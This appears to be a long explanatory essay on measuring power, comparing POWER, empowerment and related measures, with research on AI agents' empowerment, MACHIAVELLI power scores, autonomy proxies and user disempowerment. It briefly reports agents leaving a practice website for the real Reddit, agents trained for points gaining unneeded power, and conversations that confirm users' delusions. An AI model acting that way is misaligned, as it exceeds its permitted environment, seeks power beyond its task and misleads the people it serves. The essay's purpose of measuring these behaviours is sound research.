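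Suppose a company will send an employee to Paris, Rome or Oslo. An employee with a *veto* can rule out one city, and a coin toss then decides between the other two. An employee with a *request* can raise one city's chance to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Neither position offers all the prospects that the other does, because a veto can't raise any city's chance above 1/2 and a request can't reduce any city's chance below 1/5.

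If a good city is worth 1 and a bad one 0, an employee who hates Oslo and likes the other cities equally will prefer the veto (worth 1) to the request (worth 4/5). An employee who likes only Paris will prefer the request (worth 3/5) to the veto (worth 1/2). Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

Now suppose we don't know which cities employees like. If nearly all employees are easy to please, nearly all will choose the veto, and if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all will choose the request. Neither assumption favours any particular city. So whichever position we rank higher, most employees in some possible population would choose the other.

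The formal measures disagree about this case too. The table assumes that the employee always makes the best choice, and it uses ζ = 2 for individual power.

| Measure | Veto | Request |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, one bad city | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| POWER, one good city | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| POWER, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Individual power, each city a goal | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits |
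| Individual power, each city and each pair of cities a goal | 1.91 bits | 1.58 bits |

Empowerment is higher with the veto because the destination is better evidence of what the employee did. If the company sends the employee to Rome, we know the employee didn't veto Rome. Individual power is higher with the request if the only goals are single cities, since the request gives a better chance of each one. But if "Paris or Rome" and the other pairs also count as goals, individual power is higher with the veto, which can guarantee any pair.

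Someone who wants a complete ranking can reply that we usually know more about agents' goals than Tarsney assumes. For example, if the value of each city is independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, two thirds of employees will prefer the veto. This reply is reasonable, but the ranking then depends on the assumption about goals and may change for a different kind of agent.

### What individual power implies about empowerment

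There are also limits to how far the measures can diverge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that if people can reliably attain many different goals, their empowerment can't be very low. Their proof uses *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happened.

Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each works 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. An observer who sees tea come out can infer that the customer wanted tea, and can guess correctly at least 90% of the time. A theorem called Fano's inequality gives the least information that would make such accurate guesses possible. If there are N equally likely goals, no two of which can be met at once, and c is the average chance of attaining the goal pursued, then goal revelation is at least

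B = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where H(c) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability c will happen. This formula applies when c is at least 1/N, and otherwise the minimum is zero. For the drinks machine, N is 2 and H(0.9) is 0.47, so B is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. B depends only on individual power and the number of goals. With ζ = 1 and no discount, individual power is log₂(N × c).

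The customer's goal can affect what happens only through the customer's actions. Goal revelation therefore can't exceed the information that those actions carry, and empowerment is the most information that any choice of actions could carry. Together these steps give

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

For the drinks machine, B is 0.53 bits and the other three quantities are all 0.9.

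Individual power itself can be higher than empowerment, even though B can't. Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is never lower than empowerment in a one-step choice if every outcome is a goal, the person chooses perfectly and ζ is 1. In the request example, individual power would be 0.85 bits and empowerment 0.21. Both measures use bits, but it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other.

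### Seven useless switches

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain any goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four goals and three turns, and an AI system decides which controls will work. It can turn on a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which makes 8 choices per turn and 8³ = 512 possible sequences. Empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

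The system can instead turn on controls that let the person achieve any one of the four goals. The person can do this on the first, second or third turn, or not at all, so there are only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences and empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. Adding more switches would increase the difference in empowerment without limit.

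Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't calculate POWER for this example, but it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every state, including every pattern of the switches, has an independent, uniformly distributed reward. A very patient person with the switches could settle on the best of 128 patterns, for a POWER of 0.99. With the useful controls, the person could choose among only the four goals and the starting state, for a POWER of 0.83. POWER is higher for the useful controls if we assume that nobody cares about the switches, but that assumption requires some knowledge of what people want.

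In another of their examples, someone swaps the wires in a device like the drinks machine, so that each button delivers the other drink. A customer who keeps pressing the tea button for tea never gets it. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, since an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the customer wanted. Empowerment doesn't change either, but individual power falls to minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

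This counts in favour of individual power only if the customer never learns, and most people would soon start pressing the other button. POWER assumes perfect planning, so the swap wouldn't affect it. Individual power would recover fully if the model of the customer's behaviour included learning.

### Agreement in 50,000 random states

The drinks machine and the switchboard are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how well the measures agree in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the goal.

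The table shows how well the rankings of the 50 states agreed on average. The rank correlation is *Kendall's tau*, the proportion of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
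| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | not reported |

In this test, B always increases with individual power, so the two rank the states identically. The correlation between empowerment and individual power is therefore also 0.58, so they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

The measures are more alike than their low agreement about the best state suggests. Two unrelated measures would rank the same state first out of 50 only 2% of the time. Even when two measures rank different states first, the top state on one usually ranks high on the other. The state with the highest B was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

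But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the test favours agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so the test had no equivalent of the useless switches, and it had no equivalent of the swapped wires either. Agreement also fell in larger environments. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes and actions, and contain many things that nobody cares about.

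The test did not include POWER, but one version of it would have had the same correlation with empowerment as individual power did, 0.58. This version assumes that each agent wants exactly one of the five outcomes and is equally likely to want any of them. POWER is then the average of the agent's best chances of reaching each outcome. Individual power in this test is the logarithm of the sum of the same five chances, so the two measures rank the states in the same order. Other assumptions about goals could give a higher or lower correlation.

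### Objections to POWER and empowerment

Oberman compared the measures while studying AI systems that can only give advice, and needed to measure how much power people lose as they come to rely on one. Oberman wanted a measure that doesn't depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, reflects control rather than luck, is zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect, and shows how much worse off a person has become.

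Oberman rejects POWER partly because it requires an assumption about how likely each goal is. A defender can reply that Turner and colleagues' result about shuffled rewards holds whatever the original assumption is. This is a good answer when comparing a hall with three rooms to a hall with two, but it doesn't help compare the veto with the request, because neither of those contains a copy of the other.

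Oberman's other objection is that POWER counts luck as control. An agent that receives a large reward whatever it does will have high POWER, although it controls nothing. The objection is weaker if we assume that every state is equally likely to be good, because any POWER beyond that of a dead end then reflects the agent's ability to choose. It is stronger if, more realistically, some states are good for nearly everyone.

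We could remove luck by subtracting what the agent would get from the best single plan chosen without knowing its goal, but the resulting measure would no longer be monotone. Suppose a robot can enter either of two rooms. One is worth 1 to it and the other is worth nothing, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. The robot gets 1 if it acts on its goal, and the best single plan gets 0.5 on average, so its score is 0.5. Now add a third room that is worth 1 whatever the robot's goal. The best single plan is to enter that room, which also gets 1, so the score falls to 0 even though the robot has gained an option.

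Empowerment doesn't depend on assumed goals or count lucky rewards, but Oberman, like Heitzig and Potham, objects that it has no clear connection to goals. If someone's empowerment falls by 2 bits, we can't tell whether they have lost anything they care about. The useless switches are a serious example of this problem.

One possible answer is a sensor that registers only which of the four goals, if any, the person has attained. The switches then give 0 bits of empowerment and the useful controls give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but someone has to choose the goals.

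Empowerment may instead be useful when we don't know what an agent will want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine on agents that learn skills by maximizing a kind of mutual information related to empowerment. Under certain assumptions about how the agent later adapts to a goal, these skills are the best preparation for the worst goal it could be given. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the agent won't learn the best behaviour for every possible goal.

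Oberman's own measure of a person's power is what the person can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. Suppose that every day someone does a difficult task worth 1 to them, and an adviser could steer them towards an easier one worth nothing. If they follow the adviser 30% of the time, they can guarantee only 0.7 a day on average.

Now suppose the adviser always recommends whatever the person was going to do anyway. The person gets the full 1 a day. POWER is as high as it would be without the adviser, because it treats the adviser's actual behaviour as part of the surroundings. The guarantee is still 0.7, since the adviser could start giving bad advice at any time. Oberman follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. POWER and Oberman's measure therefore give different answers about whether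 this person has lost any power, and learning more about the person or the adviser wouldn't settle which is right.

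## What has been measured in AI agents that already exist?

In the examples so far, we knew every room, door and probability, but nobody has such a complete description of the world a real AI agent works in. Researchers therefore estimate an agent's power from records of what it did, or use proxies such as its permissions and the length of the tasks it can complete.

### Estimating empowerment from text

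A language-model agent reads text, such as the contents of a web page, and replies with an action, such as clicking a link. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much these actions affect what the agent sees later. Their method, EELMA, uses written records of the agent's behaviour and has three steps:

- A language model converts each page and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
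- A neural network learns to tell the page that the agent really saw some steps later from pages in other records. It does this once from the current page alone, and once from the current page and the agent's action.
- The score is the difference the action makes. If knowing that the agent clicked "Orders" makes the page it later saw twice as likely, that click scores 1 bit.

The average over all the steps in the records is the estimate of the agent's empowerment.

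Song and colleagues first tried EELMA on two puzzles for which they could calculate exactly the value it estimates. One was a small grid with boxes in the way, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. EELMA ranked positions much as the exact calculation did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. It was less reliable when a language model reworded the descriptions. In one comparison, its average for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.03 bits, when the true figure was 0.30.

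### What an agent does and what it could do

EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, which is how much information an agent's actions actually carry, given how the agent behaves. Classical empowerment is the most information those actions could carry.

Suppose an agent can open any of four files, and users request each one equally often. If it always opens the right file, classical and effective empowerment are both 2 bits. If 97% of requests are for the same file, classical empowerment is still 2 bits but effective empowerment falls to 0.24 bits, although the agent has lost no ability. Effective empowerment would fall to zero if the agent opened the same file whatever users asked for.

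A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks skill, that people gave it similar tasks, or that it held back. The baboon that rarely fights poses the same problem. In the puzzles, lack of skill is the most likely explanation, because Song and colleagues chose the goals at random. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum and the agents reached fewer of their goals.

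Effective empowerment is useful for finding out what an agent has been doing. It can't show that an agent is harmless, because it leaves out permissions the agent has never used.

### Does higher empowerment go with more success?

Song and colleagues also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. They compared empowerment with a success score that gives less credit for tasks that take more steps. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and the administration pages of a shop, though each involved only four models. The two measures were not clearly related on the shop itself, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page.

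When the researchers pooled all sixteen combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39. One possible reason is that some websites give any agent more places to go without making its tasks easier. EELMA therefore seems better suited to comparing agents on the same website than agents on different websites.

The success score also matters. The table combines the results from all four websites for the three models that Song and colleagues report in full.

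| Model | Tasks completed, out of 655 | Success score, allowing for speed | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 0.041 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.063 | 0.59 bits |
| o3 | 99 | 0.046 | 0.42 bits |

The o3 model completed the most tasks, but it usually took more steps than GPT-4o, and its empowerment was no higher than GPT-4o-mini's. Its empowerment score is therefore a misleading measure of what it can eventually achieve, regardless of speed.

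Some agents had high empowerment because they were doing the wrong thing. On the forum tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the practice site in 43 of 106 attempts, often for the real Reddit. Its empowerment was high because it saw many different pages, but it failed most of its tasks. In a test of retail customer service, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented commands. These commands were similar to the seven useless switches, since each produced a different error message.

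EELMA still did better than simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is. Across two customer-service tests, empowerment correlated with success at 0.71, while the variety of situations an agent visited correlated at −0.71. But these figures come from only six combinations of model and test.

### Memory, reasoning and passwords

An agent's empowerment score depends heavily on how people set up the agent. When Song and colleagues stopped telling agents to reason step by step before acting, their average score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent see its last three steps raised its score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

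They also studied permissions by making agents log in to the shop's administration pages with a username and password that they had to find on another page. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without that memory, it failed all 20 attempts.

Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid ones scored −0.09. The gap makes sense, because a successful login gives the agent access to many more pages. But true empowerment can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details is at least 0.09 bits too low. EELMA could help flag moments when an agent gains access to something important, but differences this small between agents would be hard to trust.

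### Adding up money and influence in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an earlier attempt to measure power in AI agents. It contains 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which a player chooses from a list of actions. Labels on the scenes record, among other things, how the player's choices affect four sources of power: physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social status. The power score adds up these effects over each game, then averages the totals over many games (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025).

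The sum depends on the units. Suppose one player gains 10 units of money and 2 of social influence, and another gains 3 of money and 8 of influence. The first player leads 12 to 11. If we make the unit of money twice as large, the second player leads 9.5 to 7.

The score also measures gains rather than how much power a player has. A queen who gains nothing during the game would score lower than a beggar who earns a few coins.

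Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. They set 100 as the power score of an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained to win points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained to win points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 language model | 12.8 | 101 |

Training an agent to win points raised its power score by 64%. The penalty removed most of that increase, and the agent lost only two points, so much of the extra power was unnecessary for winning. The language model did little better than chance, but it was a small model from 2023, so its result is almost no evidence about current models.

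Mujtaba and colleagues later used the same games and labels but added a way to steer an agent after training, which lowered its power score from 164 to 96 but also cut its points from 29.7 to 15.6. EELMA needs no labels, so it can work on ordinary websites where nobody has scored each action. Other researchers now study the agents that people use at work, but they usually measure autonomy or skill rather than power.

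### What the everyday proxies stand for

People who discuss the power of AI systems often cite figures that are easier to obtain. Each stands for a different construct.

| Proxy | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | resources, a base of power in Dahl's sense | the agent may use it badly |
| Permissions | the options open to an agent | the agent may lack the skill to use them |
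| Money handled | resources the agent controls | someone else may decide where the money goes |
| Length of tasks completed | skill | the agent may have no access to anything important |

An agent that pays a million dollars in wages from a fixed list has less choice than one that can spend a hundred dollars as it likes, but the first would rank higher on a measure of money handled.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *action space* for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can reach. This is close to what classical empowerment measures, but a list of permissions doesn't show how many distinguishable results those permissions allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating what an agent can do separately from how much it may do alone. People often mix the two, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations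 of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

Permission also differs from what the user wants. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether the agent had permission, whether its action matched their request, and whether they could undo it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports data on how much freedom agents get. Anthropic's model Claude classified nearly a million uses of tools by agents. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Newcomers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. An agent can therefore gain freedom to act without any change in its skill.

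Anthropic also found agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but could not tell whether the trades were real. Even the amount of money that agents handle is hard for a model provider to measure.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of skill comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, though agents usually finish them several times faster than the experts.

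*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

An agent with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as skilled, so time horizons in hours aren't a ratio scale of skill. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

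The time horizons are also uncertain, because people differ in how long they take on the same task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The evidence that agents are improving quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one agent's time horizon.

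### Measuring what users lose

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people lose power by using AI. They defined a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week in December 2025.

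About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. That would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them and later regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

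About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are keeping control.

The classifications are only roughly accurate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has just four levels, from "none" to "severe". A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

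Sharma and colleagues measured outcomes rather than abilities. If someone asks an AI system to draft a public comment about a forest and sends a draft that misstates their views, they count as disempowered. Their individual power wouldn't have fallen, because they could have written the comment themselves. Conversely, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS loses an ability, but they wouldn't count as disempowered unless they needed that skill to act on their values.

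### Whose power is it?

These studies score different things. METR tests a model together with software that gives it tools, and Song and colleagues found that the same model could log in with a short memory but not without one. Both results describe the running agent rather than the model alone. Anthropic often can't tell which actions belong to the same agent, because it sees its customers' requests one at a time.

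Some studies measure what a person and a model achieve together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two Claude models to speed up a program that trains AI. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't show how much either the person or the model could do alone.

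A team's power can also differ from that of its members. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, so running a thousand agents at once doesn't raise the time horizon. But a company that can run a thousand agents will get far more done than a company that can run only one.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose North University has ten agents, each of which can turn the heating in one building on or off. South University has one agent, which can set the heating in a single building to any of eight levels. All eleven agents run on the same model, and each university has a manager who can overrule its agents. The table gives classical empowerment for one heating decision, except in the last row, which shows what the agents could still control if the manager opposed them.

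| Whose power we measure | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| All the university's agents together | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| The manager | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| The agents, against the manager's wishes | 0 bits | 0 bits |

South has the more powerful individual agent, though North's agents have more power as a team. If we credit the model with everything its copies can do, it has 13 bits of power, but no one can use all of it unless the copies at the two universities can coordinate.

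North's figure of 10 bits also holds only if its agents can make different choices. If the ten copies always make the same decision, they will produce only two of the 1,024 possible heating patterns, and their effective empowerment will be at most 1 bit.

Adding the manager's 10 bits to the agents' 10 would count the same switches twice. The agents' classical empowerment is 10 bits if we assume the manager never intervenes. But by Oberman's standard of what an agent can guarantee, they have no power over the heating, because the manager could intervene.

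## What would show that measures from three fields capture one thing?

The universities' agents had 10 bits of power over the heating by one standard and none by another. Psychologists have similar disagreements about intelligence and anxiety, which, like power, nobody can observe directly. Since the 1950s they have developed tests of whether different measures capture the same thing. In principle, these tests could show whether biologists, economists and AI researchers all mean one thing by power. But the tests need cases that more than one field can measure, and such cases are rare.

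### Evidence that a measure works

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to tell whether a test measures something like anxiety when there is no perfect measure to check it against. In their invented example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure how prone students are to anxiety, or how much they care about academic success. Anxiety is the better interpretation because high scorers also seem tense to the people they live with, as anxious students should, and scores are unrelated to career aims, though they should be related if the test measured academic ambition.

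A measure has *construct validity* to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Researchers test this using a theory of what the construct should and shouldn't be related to. For example, Parker's theory predicts that when two equally hungry baboons want the same fruit, the one with the higher resource holding potential (RHP) will usually get it. If the heavier baboon usually gets it, that is evidence that body mass is a reasonable measure of RHP.

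Researchers who mean different things by a word will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who counts only open attacks as aggressiveness and another who includes repressed hostility. The first will think a test that detects repressed hostility is faulty, while the second will think it valid. Likewise, a biologist who thinks all power rests on force would object to a measure that rated Stammbach's lever-working macaque as powerful, and Lewis would object to one that didn't.

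### Campbell and Fiske's table

Two measures can correlate just because researchers used the same method for both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table. Different measures of one trait should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits do.

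Suppose a researcher wants to measure power and boldness in a troop of baboons. The researcher could watch the troop, counting how often others give way to each baboon and how often each baboon approaches the researcher's car. The researcher could also run experiments, recording which baboons win a pile of maize and how quickly each takes food from beside a rubber snake. Here are two invented sets of results, with the correlations between measures of the same trait in bold.

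Invented results that pass:

| | Power, watching | Boldness, watching | Power, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness, watching | 0.35 | | |
| Power, experiment | **0.70** | 0.15 | |
| Boldness, experiment | 0.20 | **0.65** | 0.30 |

Invented results that fail:

| | Power, watching | Boldness, watching | Power, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness, watching | 0.75 | | |
| Power, experiment | **0.25** | 0.20 | |
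| Boldness, experiment | 0.30 | **0.20** | 0.70 |

In the first table, the two measures of power agree better with each other than either does with a measure of boldness. In the second, scores depend mostly on the method. The researcher may have seen some baboons more often than others, and so recorded more of everything they did. In the experiments, hungry baboons would do well at both tasks. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* warns that confounding factors like these can make an animal's results on different tasks correlate even if the tasks don't draw on a shared ability.

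In real data, measures meant to capture the same thing often correlate weakly. Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1937 study in which Anderson measured hunger and thirst in rats by how readily each rat crossed an obstruction to reach food or water, and by how much it ran in a wheel. Rats that ran a lot when hungry also ran a lot when thirsty, with a correlation of 0.87, but the two measures of thirst correlated at only 0.33. The wheel scores probably reflected how much each rat liked running.

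### One word for two things, or two words for one

In psychology, the *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two things are different because they have different names. Campbell and Fiske give an example of each.

In a study of people's attitudes to their father and to their boss, the term "attitude to authority" covered at least two things. The two attitudes correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which alone would seem to show a general attitude to authority, but at only 0.23 on a checklist. The interview and checklist results for attitudes to the boss didn't agree at all (a correlation of −0.10).

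Three parts of a test of social intelligence tended to correlate less with each other (0.23 to 0.31) than with questions of other kinds from a test of general mental alertness (0.29 to 0.40). "Social intelligence" therefore seemed to be a new name for something psychologists already measured.

The word "power" may cover several constructs, or it may be another name for size, since heavy baboons, large firms and AI systems with a lot of compute all tend to score highly on measures of power. A good test would therefore also measure size and check whether the measures of power correlate more strongly with each other than with size.

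Poor measurement can also make one construct look like two, as may have happened with Hall's low correlations between economic measures. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that a low correlation between apes' scores on two tasks may mean that the tasks require different abilities or just that the scores are imprecise. Researchers can check the precision by repeating each task, since precise scores should hardly change.

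Even psychologists often skip these checks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Does the same score mean the same thing in every group?

A measure can work well within each of two groups and still be useless for comparing them. For example, body mass might predict who wins among baboons and among spotted hyenas without showing whether a particular baboon could beat a particular hyena. A mass of 35 kilograms would be very large for a baboon but small for an adult spotted hyena.

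*Measurement invariance* means that the same score indicates the same level of the construct in every group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) expresses this as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

where x is the score, w the true level, v the group, and F the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know someone's true level, knowing their group shouldn't change the score we expect.

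Personality tests fail this condition when language models take them. The BFI-2, a standard questionnaire, includes pairs of opposite statements, so someone who agrees that they are talkative should disagree that they are quiet. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave the questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both kinds of statement, by up to 1.5 points on the scale, and their answers didn't group into the five personality traits that people's answers do. A common check of whether answers to a test's items are consistent with each other still gave good results, so researchers using only that check would have missed the problem.

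*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* concludes that either the models lacked a human-like personality or the tests measured something else in them. Newer models may answer differently, but researchers would have to check for invariance again before comparing their scores with people's.

Giving every group the same task isn't enough to show that the measures capture one thing. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, notes that the same task can test different things in different species. For instance, a puzzle box with a latch tests a monkey's reasoning but may only test whether a dog can work the latch with its paws.

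### A baboon has no market share

To calculate a correlation, we need both scores for every case. A biologist can score 50 baboons for resource-holding potential (RHP), and an economist can score 50 firms for market power, but nothing determines which baboon goes with which firm. If we paired them by rank, strongest with strongest, the rankings would agree perfectly. They would also agree perfectly if we paired the baboons with 50 mountains ranked by height, so the agreement wouldn't show that RHP and market power are the same thing.

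Campbell and Fiske's test therefore needs cases that two fields can both measure. The closest cases are firms that economists model as an evolving population, AI agents that run businesses, and simulated creatures that have to stay alive.

### Firms as an evolving population

Some economists, including Stanley Metcalfe, have modelled competition between firms with the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how types spread in a population. In its simplest form,

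change in s = s × (f − f̄),

where s is a firm's market share, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by market share. A firm that grows faster than average gains share, just as a type of plant with above-average fitness becomes more common.

The equation makes no prediction until someone specifies what makes firms grow. Suppose a firm's growth rate is 10 percentage points above average for every dollar its marginal cost is below the industry average. The table applies this assumption for one year to the four firms from the Cournot example, whose share-weighted average cost is $8.50. The largest firm's share rises by 0.40 × 0.10 × (8.50 − 8.00) = 0.02, or two percentage points. Relative fitness is next year's share divided by this year's.

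| Share now | Marginal cost | Share next year | Relative fitness | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $8.00 | 42% | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 30% | $8.50 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 20% | $9.00 | 19% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 10% | $9.50 | 9% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Relative fitness and the Lerner index are perfectly correlated here, but only because low costs increase both. A firm can lose fitness by using its market power. For example, if the largest firm raises its price from $10 to $12 and its rivals don't, its Lerner index rises to 0.33, but if enough customers leave, its share will shrink and its relative fitness will fall below 1.

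A more basic problem is that growth in market share counts as fitness only by the model's definition. Firms don't have offspring, and baboons have no equivalent of a merger. Fitness is also better understood as what power is for than as a kind of power, so even a perfect match between fitness and market power wouldn't show that market power resembles a baboon's strength or leverage.

### AI agents that run a business

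In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude set the prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic tracked the shop's net worth, which measures success rather than power. But an economist could calculate a Lerner index from the prices and costs, and it would be negative for the cubes.

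Calvano and colleagues studied market power more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by letting simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level without communicating.

Neither study calculated empowerment, but we can calculate it in a simple case. Suppose an AI agent runs a petrol station whose marginal cost is $8 a gallon. The agent can charge any whole-dollar price from $8 to $15, and its sensor measures only how much petrol it sells.

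| Situation | Price charged | Lerner index | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical rival across the road charges $8 | $8 | 0 | 1 bit |
| No rival | $12 | 0.33 | 3 bits |
| No rival, but the law fixes the price | $12 | 0.33 | 0 bits |

With the rival there, the agent can bring about only two results, because it sells to half the drivers at $8 and to nobody at any higher price. Without the rival, each of the eight prices leads to different sales, so the agent has 3 bits of empowerment. By both measures, the agent is more powerful without the rival. But if the law fixes the price, the agent has a high Lerner index and no empowerment, so the two measures rank this situation and the one with the rival in opposite orders. If the sensor registered the price instead of the sales, the agent would have 3 bits with the rival there too.

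### Do empowered creatures live longer?

Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that organisms behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment when they have no specific goal. Natural selection can't prepare an animal for every situation, so a general tendency to keep control might be useful. If this is right, empowerment should be related to survival.

Part of that relationship holds by definition. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that a dead agent has no empowerment, since nothing it does makes any difference. A fairer test is whether living creatures with more empowerment go on to live longer than those with less.

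Whether empowerment distinguishes a starving creature from a well-fed one depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose a starving creature is in a long corridor, with enough energy for six more steps and no food within 20 steps. At each step it can move one place left or right, or stay put. Over five steps it can reach 11 places, so its empowerment is 3.46 bits, the same as a well-fed creature's. Over seven steps its empowerment is zero, because it will be dead whatever it does, while the well-fed creature's is 3.91 bits.

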